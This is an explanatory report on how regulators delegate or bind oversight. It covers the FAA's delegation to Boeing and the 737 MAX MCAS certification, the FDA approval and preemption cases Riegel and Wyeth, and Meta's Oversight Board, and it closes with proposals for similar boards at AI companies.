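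### How the FAA approves an aircraft

*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, from the travel blog View from the Wing, distinguishes the main certificates. A type certificate means a design complies with the safety rules. A production certificate means the manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms it matches the design and is safe to fly.

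A manufacturer seeking a type certificate first settles with the FAA which rules apply. It then writes certification plans that set out how it will show compliance with each rule, and does the tests and analyses. Finally, somebody has to determine whether the results show compliance.

Manufacturers can also apply to amend an existing certificate, in which case they have to assess only the parts they have changed and the parts those changes affect. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for an amended certificate in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

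Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company set up a unit of employees, known as designees, who make compliance findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply the data, and the designees judge whether it shows compliance. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and audits the unit.

There are good reasons to delegate. The people who understand a new aircraft best mostly work for the company that designed it. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. A large programme produces an enormous number of documents over about five years, and a finished airliner earns no money while it waits for a government inspector. Delegation also lets the regulator spend its time on whatever is new or dangerous.

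*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, states that most of the world's aviation authorities delegate in some form. The team's chairman noted that American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. Safer engines and better pilot training also contributed to that record, but it is still evidence that delegation is not reckless in itself. The team thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved.

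### Answering to the FAA and to Boeing

A designee answers to the FAA for each finding, but Boeing controls the designee's pay and career. While Boeing was developing the MAX, the head of its designee unit was also a Boeing vice president. By contrast, METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees.

FAA rules require companies to protect designees from undue pressure. In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its designees, 39% of those who responded said they perceived such pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to congressional investigators, and it appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The survey measured perceived pressure, so it doesn't show how many designees gave in to it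 or how many of their findings were wrong.

Boeing's procedures also made it harder for designees to talk to the FAA. A designee with a problem had to try to solve it within the unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with FAA engineers only on technical questions about the FAA's documented methods, and the designee then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. These rules did little to encourage designees to tell the FAA if a colleague was playing down a danger.

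An FAA office of 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some may have been new to the job. They had to supervise the designees and make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

### MCAS on its way to approval

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the MAX's two sensors for the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

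Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable handling near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser further at low speed. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment were never updated to include this change.

The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit, and it delegated more as the project went on. At first it kept responsibility for accepting the MCAS safety documents, but it later delegated those too, so it was partly responsible for its own ignorance about MCAS.

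#### What the FAA was told

Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the information was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737, and reached groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

One of these was that a pilot would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance, and several that showed pilots taking much longer.

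The team also questioned how Boeing calculated the probability of one kind of MCAS failure. Boeing had classed the failure as "hazardous", so its probability had to be below one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability by one in a thousand, to allow for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. With this method, a failure probability of just under one in 10,000 is enough. The team thought that the one-in-a-thousand figure, which came from guidance on handling tests, was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation.

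People inside Boeing knew more than they passed on, as the House staff's findings show:

| When | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four designees who knew about this told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, since calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact"; a designee agreed | No evidence that the designee told the FAA |
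| March 2016 | Two senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS | Hours later, officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | A designee raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data | The designee did not tell the FAA |

The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of MCAS. Most pilots moving to the MAX did not know MCAS existed.

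Some of this silence broke no rules; Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result, for example. The designee who raised concerns in 2016 did part of the job well by spotting problems that later contributed to both crashes. But the concerns stayed within Boeing, which did not deal with them properly.

#### Who understood the system

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority over MCAS while Boeing had real authority, because the FAA had too little information to disagree. Knowledge of MCAS was incomplete within Boeing too. According to the House staff, the MAX's chief project engineer, one of the two managers who approved the redesign, did so without fully understanding MCAS.

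The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser, and the analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other means of raising the nose. The review team had the advantage of knowing which system to examine, but a regulator should look at a new use of a control surface even if nobody suspects a fault.

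The FAA would still have had problems if it had made every finding itself, because an independent engineer with a good objection can achieve little when managers want to keep the manufacturer happy. The House staff documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including one about protecting the 787 from lightning. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation, 49% of responding employees believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

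Experts also disagree about whether Boeing should have had to apply for a new type certificate. Those who spoke to a committee set up by the Department of Transportation said a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX told the Senate that their claim was "utterly incorrect", because an amended certificate let Boeing avoid many newer safety rules. The engineer is clearly right about the rules, and a modern crew alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. But a new certificate would not by itself have forced Boeing to tell the FAA about the simulator test.

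### The crashes and who answered for them

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do, but left the MAX in service. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, again because of false sensor readings, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

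Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Even if it had, that is a weak defence, because the rules did not cover every way automated systems could interact. Boeing remained responsible for delivering a safe aircraft, regardless of who had signed the findings.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA by deceiving the officials who assessed pilot training for the MAX. The FAA's approval was little help against that charge, because Boeing was accused of misleading the people whose judgement it needed. Boeing was never convicted, and a judge dismissed the charge in 2025 at the government's request.

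### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions respond directly to the history of MCAS:

- Companies that design aircraft used to choose their own designees. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one.
- The FAA assigns advisers to designees, and companies may not forbid designees to contact the agency.
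- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a designee's work can face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats and harassment, but also giving designees other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on them.

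The duty to disclose may matter more than the protections for designees because it puts the burden on the company. The FAA no longer has to rely on an employee being brave enough to volunteer bad news, but it still needs enough specialists to understand what the company discloses.

The Act left designees on the company's payroll. It also created a panel of outside experts to examine how Boeing and other airliner manufacturers used their delegated powers. The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, and found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of its designees, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. A ban on threats does little to prevent this, because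 a manager can always give another reason for a slightly smaller pay rise.

### Powers withdrawn and returned

The FAA has also taken some powers back. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and FAA inspectors continued to issue them for every new MAX after the model returned to service in November 2020. In February 2022 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for new 787s, because of production defects. Boeing's unit kept its other powers.

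View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to give the power back to Boeing in August 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria and that problems with the 737 had been getting worse. The attempt stalled in January 2024, when a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA itself had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, so a government inspector's approval at the end of production had not prevented the defect.

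The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, an arrangement that the FAA (2025) called "limited delegation". The arrangement was a rough experiment because both sets of inspectors checked aircraft from the same production lines. If Boeing's designees had been much more lenient than the FAA's inspectors, they should have recorded fewer problems.

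The FAA (2026) announced in July that eight months of data had shown comparable findings in both sets of weeks, but it gave no figures. Boeing's designees knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, which gave them a strong reason to be thorough. That reason is weaker now that the comparison has ended. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits, and that the change lets its inspectors look for problems earlier in production. The Alaska Airlines accident suggests that this may be a better use of their time.

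Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. According to the trade publication Airways, this power covers individual aircraft, not their designs. Boeing can't use it to approve the MAX 7 or MAX 10 variants. In May 2025, the FAA renewed the authorisation for Boeing's whole designee unit for three years.

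## Drugs and medical devices: whether approval excuses the maker

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and high-risk medical devices in the United States. A company has to obey a refusal, but the effect of an approval is more controversial, because patients injured by an approved product often sue its maker. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that approval of a device blocks most of these lawsuits, but a year later it ruled that approval of a drug's label does not.

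### What the FDA decides

Congress first required companies to apply for approval of new drugs in 1938, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). To keep a drug off the market, the FDA had to prove it was harmful, and if the agency did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect. Since 1962 the company has had to prove its drug is safe when used as the label describes, and to provide substantial evidence that it works. The FDA approves the exact wording of the label along with the drug.

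Congress extended approval to medical devices in 1976, after reports linked a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, to serious infections and several deaths. The strictest procedure is premarket approval, which the Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) describes. The company submits every safety study it knows of or reasonably should know of, along with the design, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. It approves the device if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, weighing the likely benefits and risks. An approved device can still be very dangerous. Under a special procedure, the FDA once approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

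Most new devices never go through premarket approval. A company can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one that is exempt. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by this route, known as 510(k), and gave premarket approval to only 32.

If the FDA can't approve a device as proposed, it may send an "approvable" letter asking for more information or for the company's agreement to certain conditions. A "not approvable" letter lists the reasons for refusal and, where practical, what the company could do about them. For drugs, the FDA lists the deficiencies in a "complete response letter". The company then decides whether to fix the problems, withdraw the application or contest the refusal, but it can't sell the product in the meantime.

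After a device is approved, its maker needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness. The maker must also report deaths, serious injuries and new studies. The FDA must withdraw its approval if it concludes that the device is unsafe when used as the label describes.

### *Riegel v. Medtronic*

In 1996 a doctor tried to widen one of Charles Riegel's coronary arteries with a Medtronic balloon catheter that had received premarket approval two years earlier. The label advised against using it in heavily calcified arteries like Riegel's, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, claiming that the catheter's design, label and manufacture were defective.

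The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law overrode, or pre-empted, the Riegels' claims. It didn't decide whether the catheter was defective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling covers claims about the design, testing, manufacture, labelling and sale of an approved device, to the extent that they would require more of the maker than the FDA did.

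The 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, therefore had to show that the device was subject to both federal and state requirements. He reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on a particular device because the maker has to build it almost exactly as the application describes. The duties that juries enforce in injury cases are state requirements, in his view, because a company that loses such a case has broken a legal duty. Scalia also thought juries were poorly placed to judge a design, because they see the patient it injured while the patients it helped "are not represented in court".

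Justice John Paul Stevens doubted that Congress had meant to block injury suits, but agreed that the law's wording did so. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw that Congress had wanted to stop states from running their own approval systems for devices, as California had begun to do. Congress knew that people had filed more than 500 lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield by early 1976, yet she found no sign that it wanted to end such suits. Congress had also given injured patients no federal right to compensation to replace those suits. Ginsburg's account of Congress's purpose is convincing, but the majority's reading of the text is more natural.

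#### What patients can still claim

Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules and state law provides a remedy, because such a claim adds nothing to the federal requirements. They can also sue over devices that reached the market through 510(k). The Supreme Court allowed these suits in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) because in a 510(k) review the FDA checks whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. The protection therefore covers only makers whose devices passed the stricter review.

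Proving that a maker broke the FDA's rules can be difficult. Courts have held that a recall does not by itself show a violation, as Baird (2024) explains on a blog for defence lawyers. The law firm Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) describes a suit over a device with a short-circuit problem. The FDA had since approved a corrected version, but the court ruled that the maker was still protected because the agency had never withdrawn approval of the original. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court blocked state-law claims that a company had defrauded the FDA, leaving the agency to punish such fraud.

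### *Wyeth v. Levine*

On 7 April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. To treat her nausea, a physician assistant injected Wyeth's drug Phenergan directly into a vein, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. A drip would have almost eliminated this risk, because it doesn't flow properly if the needle is in an artery. The label warned about gangrene but had no specific warning about IV push. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

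Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label whose exact wording the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3, because an FDA rule lets a drug maker strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth replied that the rule applied only to new information, but a new analysis of old reports would have counted, and there had been at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s. To escape liability on this ground, Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, which it did not have.

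Wyeth also argued that juries would undermine the FDA if they could find an approved label inadequate. In 2006 the FDA had said that its approval of a label overrides conflicting state law. The majority gave this no weight because the agency had reversed its longstanding view without consulting the states or properly explaining the change. The majority also pointed out that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while each maker knew far more about its own. Stevens wrote for the majority that the maker "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times".

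Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the FDA had considered the dangers of IV push and decided to keep it as an option. In 1975 the agency, aware of five amputations, proposed that doctors stop giving Phenergan with a syringe system used only for IV push. It then agreed with Wyeth to improve the instructions instead. The following year an advisory committee recommended an additional warning but not a ban. Alito also doubted that another warning would have helped Levine, since the physician assistant had disregarded at least six.

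Alito showed that the FDA had paid more attention to IV push than the majority acknowledged. But an agency that decides not to ban a method might still accept a stronger warning about it, so his evidence does not meet the majority's standard.

### Why the results differ

| | *Riegel* (2008) | *Wyeth* (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA had approved | A catheter, including its design and label | A drug and the wording of its label |
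| Whether the law expressly overrides state requirements | Yes | No |
| Effect of approval on lawsuits | Blocks most claims | Does not block a claim that the warning was inadequate |
| Vote | 8–1 | 6–3 |

In 1976 Congress wrote the clause for devices but no similar one for prescription drugs. States had started approving devices because there was no federal system, but they had no comparable systems for drugs. The different outcomes therefore don't mean that the FDA reviews devices more carefully than drugs. Ginsburg considered drug approval at least as rigorous, and Alito quoted her on this in *Wyeth* to argue that drug makers deserved the same protection.

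#### Later rulings

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the effect of *Wyeth*. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) and *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it blocked claims against makers of generic drugs. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup®, Federal Preemption, and the Limits of EPA* explains that those makers cannot change their warnings independently. A generic drug's label has to match the brand-name version's. Patients injured by the same drug may therefore have different rights depending on whether they received the generic or brand-name version.

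In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court clarified what "clear evidence" means. A maker has to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA told the maker it would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the maker has shown this. The rule gives companies a reason to tell the FDA about dangers, because they get no protection for those they don't disclose.

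In June 2026 the Court extended the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides. John Durnell had won $1.25 million from Monsanto after claiming that its weedkiller Roundup gave him cancer and should have carried a warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one. According to Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the Court ruled 7–2 that the approved label was itself a federal requirement, so a state could not require an additional warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the federal requirement was the law's continuing ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that Missouri law matched this ban without adding to it.

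The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products with similar preemption clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. That prediction may be too broad, because a 1997 law on those two products expressly preserves product liability suits. Prescription drugs still have no preemption clause, so *Wyeth* remains the rule for brand-name makers.

### Whether protected makers take less care

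Economic theory predicts that a company will take less care if approval ends its liability. *Riegel* makes it possible to test this prediction because it suddenly protected some device makers from lawsuits, but the evidence so far is limited.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling. Approvals in high-risk categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones, which suggests that companies had noticed their new protection. This doesn't show that they became careless, because some of the additional devices may have been useful products that the fear of lawsuits had kept off the market. The study also found changes in how doctors used devices, consistent with liability shifting from makers to doctors.

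Other evidence comes from devices that the FDA moved into a lower risk class. A device that moves from the highest class to the middle one usually no longer needs premarket approval, so its maker faces a lighter review but loses the protection of *Riegel*. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers compared reclassified devices with several control groups, including similar devices and devices that the FDA reclassified later. He found more innovation and no significant increase in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices. Reports of harm became less frequent for some types of device, possibly because companies were more worried about lawsuits.

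That would support keeping makers liable, but some rates of reported harm rose after devices moved out of the highest class, the moves that matter most for *Riegel*. Each move also changed the review and the liability at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change affected safety.

Liability also has drawbacks. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits with new product launches at leading device companies. After a lawsuit, the company sued and others selling the same kind of device became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less. Patients lost out only if the missing products would have been safe and useful.

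None of these results directly measures how carefully makers test their devices. *Riegel* protected only the makers of devices with premarket approval, so a better test would compare injuries from those devices with injuries from 510(k) devices, before and after 2008. Recalls would be harder to interpret because companies start most of them voluntarily. A maker that no longer fears lawsuits might have less reason to recall a faulty device, or might recall it sooner because admitting the fault is less risky.

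### Should approval limit liability?

The best argument for protecting makers from lawsuits is that the FDA is better at weighing a product's benefits against its risks for all patients than a jury looking at one injury. If juries in different states demand different designs or warnings, a maker may be unable to satisfy them all. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority in *Wyeth*, warned that lawsuits may also raise prices until some sick people can't get the drugs they need. He suggested that the FDA could issue specific regulations on when its label requirements should also limit what states may demand.

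Opponents point out that some dangers appear only after many people have used a product. When the Riegels' lawyer raised this at oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether reporting duties and the FDA's power to withdraw approval already dealt with the problem (Supreme Court transcript, 2007). Those measures help, but the FDA depends heavily on the maker to notice a pattern and report it. The dissent in the Roundup case warned that makers protected from lawsuits may have less reason to seek stronger warnings when new evidence appears, according to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI.

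Withdrawing approval also doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt. The case note *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* objects that, under *Riegel*, the patient bears the cost if the FDA approves a device by mistake. This seems especially unfair when the maker could have discovered the danger more easily than the FDA or the patient.

Approval can also count in a maker's favour without ending the case. Ginsburg noted that most states let juries treat compliance with regulations as one piece of evidence that a company took enough care. The judge in Levine's trial gave a similar instruction, and the jury still found Wyeth negligent. A maker that has done everything the FDA asked can therefore lose, but it can explain why the FDA's judgement was sound, and the patient can try to show what the FDA missed.

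## Meta's Oversight Board: a company that bound itself to an outside ruling

Facebook, now called Meta, set up the Oversight Board, a group of independent experts, and promised to obey its rulings on whether individual posts should be removed, though no law required it to. The Board took its first cases in late 2020. A few months later, Facebook asked it to rule on the suspension of Donald Trump, and the Board sent the hardest part of the decision back to Facebook.

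### What Meta has to obey

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) lets the Board instruct Meta to allow a post, remove it, or change a label such as a warning screen. Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so could break the law. The Board can therefore replace Meta's decision with its own, which is more than a veto, but only for the post in question. Meta also applies the ruling to identical posts it finds in a similar context, if it decides that this is technically and operationally feasible.

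On anything more general, the Board can only make recommendations. Meta has to consider them and respond publicly, but it can reject them. The Board judges posts mainly by Meta's own policies and values, with particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. Meta can rewrite those policies, so it controls most of the rules the Board applies.

In June 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but the recommendation was not binding, and Meta refused to suspend him.

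### Members, money and deadlines

Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs, then picked the other original members with them. Today a committee of the Board proposes new members, the Board votes on them, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes.

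The trust also pays for the Board. Meta selects the trustees, who approve the budget but have no say in cases. According to Lawfare, Meta put $130 million into the trust to cover the first six years. It later promised another $150 million, and the Oversight Board says such contributions are irrevocable. Meta therefore can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to give more when the trust runs low.

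Meta also can't abolish the Board's powers on its own, because Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees must all agree to any change to the charter.

Cases come from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, or from Meta itself. The Board chooses which ones to hear. It can't hear cases about WhatsApp or private messages, among other things. The bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025) set these time limits:

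| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A user appeals to the Board | 15 days after Meta's final decision |
| The Board selects the case | 90 days, or longer in exceptional circumstances |
| The Board rules on a standard case | A target of 90 days after it announces the case |
| The Board rules on an urgent case | 30 days |
| Meta carries out the ruling | 7 days |
| Meta responds to recommendations | 60 days |

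A standard case can therefore take about six months from appeal to ruling, and by then most posts have long since reached their audience. In urgent cases, Meta can make an interim decision while it waits for the ruling.

### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video asking the rioters to go home and telling them, "We love you. You're very special." In a second post, he wrote of "great patriots" and urged people to remember the day forever. Facebook removed both posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely" and for at least two weeks.

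Facebook referred the case to the Board on 21 January, the day after Trump left office. It asked whether it had been right to bar him indefinitely, and it asked for recommendations on suspending political leaders in general. It also told the Board that it wanted to be able to go further, including by banning him permanently. In effect, Facebook was asking the Board to approve a penalty that Facebook could later end or make permanent, without saying what criteria it would use to decide.

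The Board ruled in May. It agreed that the posts severely violated Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence, and that the continuing danger justified the restrictions of 6 and 7 January. But it rejected the indefinite suspension. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. Its published rules didn't mention indefinite suspension, and Facebook had set no criteria for ending one.

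The Board gave Facebook six months to decide on a penalty and justify it. It could have overturned the suspension altogether, but that would have restored the accounts of someone whose posts it had just found dangerous. It could also have tried to set the penalty itself, such as a permanent ban, but that would have spared Facebook the choice. The Board wrote in *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* that by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities".

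The new penalty had to reflect the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm. It also had to follow rules that were clear, necessary and proportionate. A minority of the Board wanted to add minimum criteria, but the majority preferred to give guidance as recommendations, which left Facebook more discretion.

Reason magazine (2021) commented that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, might say that avoiding ultimate responsibility was the entire point of creating the Board. He would have had some grounds to complain, since Facebook had promised to obey the Board's answer and received only part of one. But the Board's job was to check whether Facebook followed its rules, and Facebook had no rule for how long a suspension like this one should last, so the Board would have had to invent a length.

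#### What Facebook did with the decision

Facebook responded within about a month of the Board's ruling, which had allowed it six. On 4 June 2021 it suspended Trump for two years, counted from 7 January. It applied a new scale of penalties, from one month to two years, for public figures who violate its rules during violence or unrest. Facebook also promised to consult experts at the end of the two years on whether the risk to public safety had receded. In January 2023 Meta concluded that the risk had receded enough, and it soon restored the accounts, with heavier penalties for any new violations.

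The Board sent the decision back to the Facebook executives who had first made it. They still chose the outcome, but now had to put the penalty's length and the reason for it on record by a deadline. Sending the case back also produced a general rule, which a ruling on Trump alone might not have done. The rule was a weak constraint in his case because Facebook wrote it with him in mind and then gave him the maximum penalty it allowed. The Board also had no binding say in his return.

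Meta also still had to answer for the suspension in court. In January 2025, it agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension, even though the Board had found the original restrictions justified.

### How often Meta loses, and how often it listens

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. In September 2026, the Board's homepage still gave lower figures of more than 250 recommendations, with 60% implemented or in progress. Meta says it has carried out every decision and most of the recommendations.

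In 2021 the Board overturned Meta's decision in 14 of 20 cases. In 2023 it issued more than 50 decisions and overturned Meta in about 90% of them. Much of the rise probably comes from summary decisions, a new type of case the Board uses when Meta has already admitted its mistake and reversed its decision. Neither figure shows how often Meta gets posts wrong in general, because the Board picks a few difficult or revealing cases from an enormous number of appeals.

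### Meta changes its rules

In January 2025 Zuckerberg replaced Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. He also relaxed the company's rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He did not need the Board's consent for any of these changes. He argued that moderation had led to "too much censorship", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Many observers thought he wanted to please the incoming Trump administration.

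The Board responded in April, criticising Meta for acting "hastily". BusinessWorld's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that the Board urged Meta to assess whether the changes could do more harm in some countries than in others, especially those in armed conflict. The Board also wanted Meta to publish results every six months on how well Community Notes was working. In a ruling published that month, it told Meta to take down two posts about immigration that broke the company's policy on hateful conduct. Meta had to comply with that ruling, but it only had to respond to the Board's criticism of its rules, which affect billions of users.

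Meta was more willing to consult the Board before it took Community Notes abroad. It asked for advice in November 2025 and received it in March 2026. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the Board's proposed criteria for excluding a country or delaying the launch there, such as a repressive government, an armed conflict or an approaching election. The Board also doubted that the notes could be Meta's main tool against misinformation, because they appear late and few users see them. It did not tell Meta to stop the expansion, and its advice would not have been binding if it had. In September, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board again warned of risks, according to the German report *Meta* (2026).

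#### Money in 2026

The Board's future was in doubt by then. In April 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering ending the Board's funding, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. In May Meta gave another $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. That is less than half of one year's funding under Meta's 2024 pledge of at least $30 million a year for three years. techyes' *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which also relays Platformer's reporting, adds that Meta had already cut funding earlier in the year and may stop paying after 2028.

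There is little sign so far that Board members go easy on Meta, though they have a reason to, because they depend on it for their next budget. In October 2026, five months after the new funding, the Board's co-chairs publicly criticised Meta for removing content linked to Brazil's election and to "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

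### Is the binding power too narrow?

Critics of the Board say that it rules on single posts while Meta keeps the choices that matter most. Meta's algorithms determine which posts millions of people see, and the Board can't issue binding orders about their design. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* says that this kind of technological design is often a more consequential form of governance than platforms' written rules and appeals.

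The Trump case supports the critics. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether Facebook's news feed and other features had made Trump's posts more visible. Facebook has to provide only information that is "reasonably required" for a decision, and it refused partly because it said some of the information did not meet that standard. Without the missing information, the Board found it difficult to judge whether milder measures, taken earlier, might have been enough. The Board recommended that Facebook review its own contribution to the events of 6 January, but could not order the review.

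Suzanne Nossel, a Board member, accepts part of the criticism. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she calls the Board's powers "sharply limited", but argues that people who think it toothless only strengthen the case for giving users real recourse. She also credits the Board's recommendations with pressing Meta to tell users which rule their post broke and to reveal when Meta has blocked content at a government's request. The Board can ask for changes like these when it rules on a single post, and they can help far more people than the ruling itself.

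These changes are useful, but they mostly require Meta to explain itself better, which is a small concession. An adoption rate of 75% gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change to the news feed. The events of January 2025 suggest that the Board's advice has much less influence when Meta strongly wants to do something else.

Giving the Board binding power over policy would also have a drawback, because Meta could then blame the Board for its most unpopular rules, much as Facebook had hoped to let the Board settle Trump's penalty.

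### Proposals to copy the Board for AI

Yoshino and Lemos want companies that build frontier AI to set up similar bodies. At a minimum, each body would have:

- funding that the company can't take back
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- a defined remit, with a clear line between binding decisions and advice
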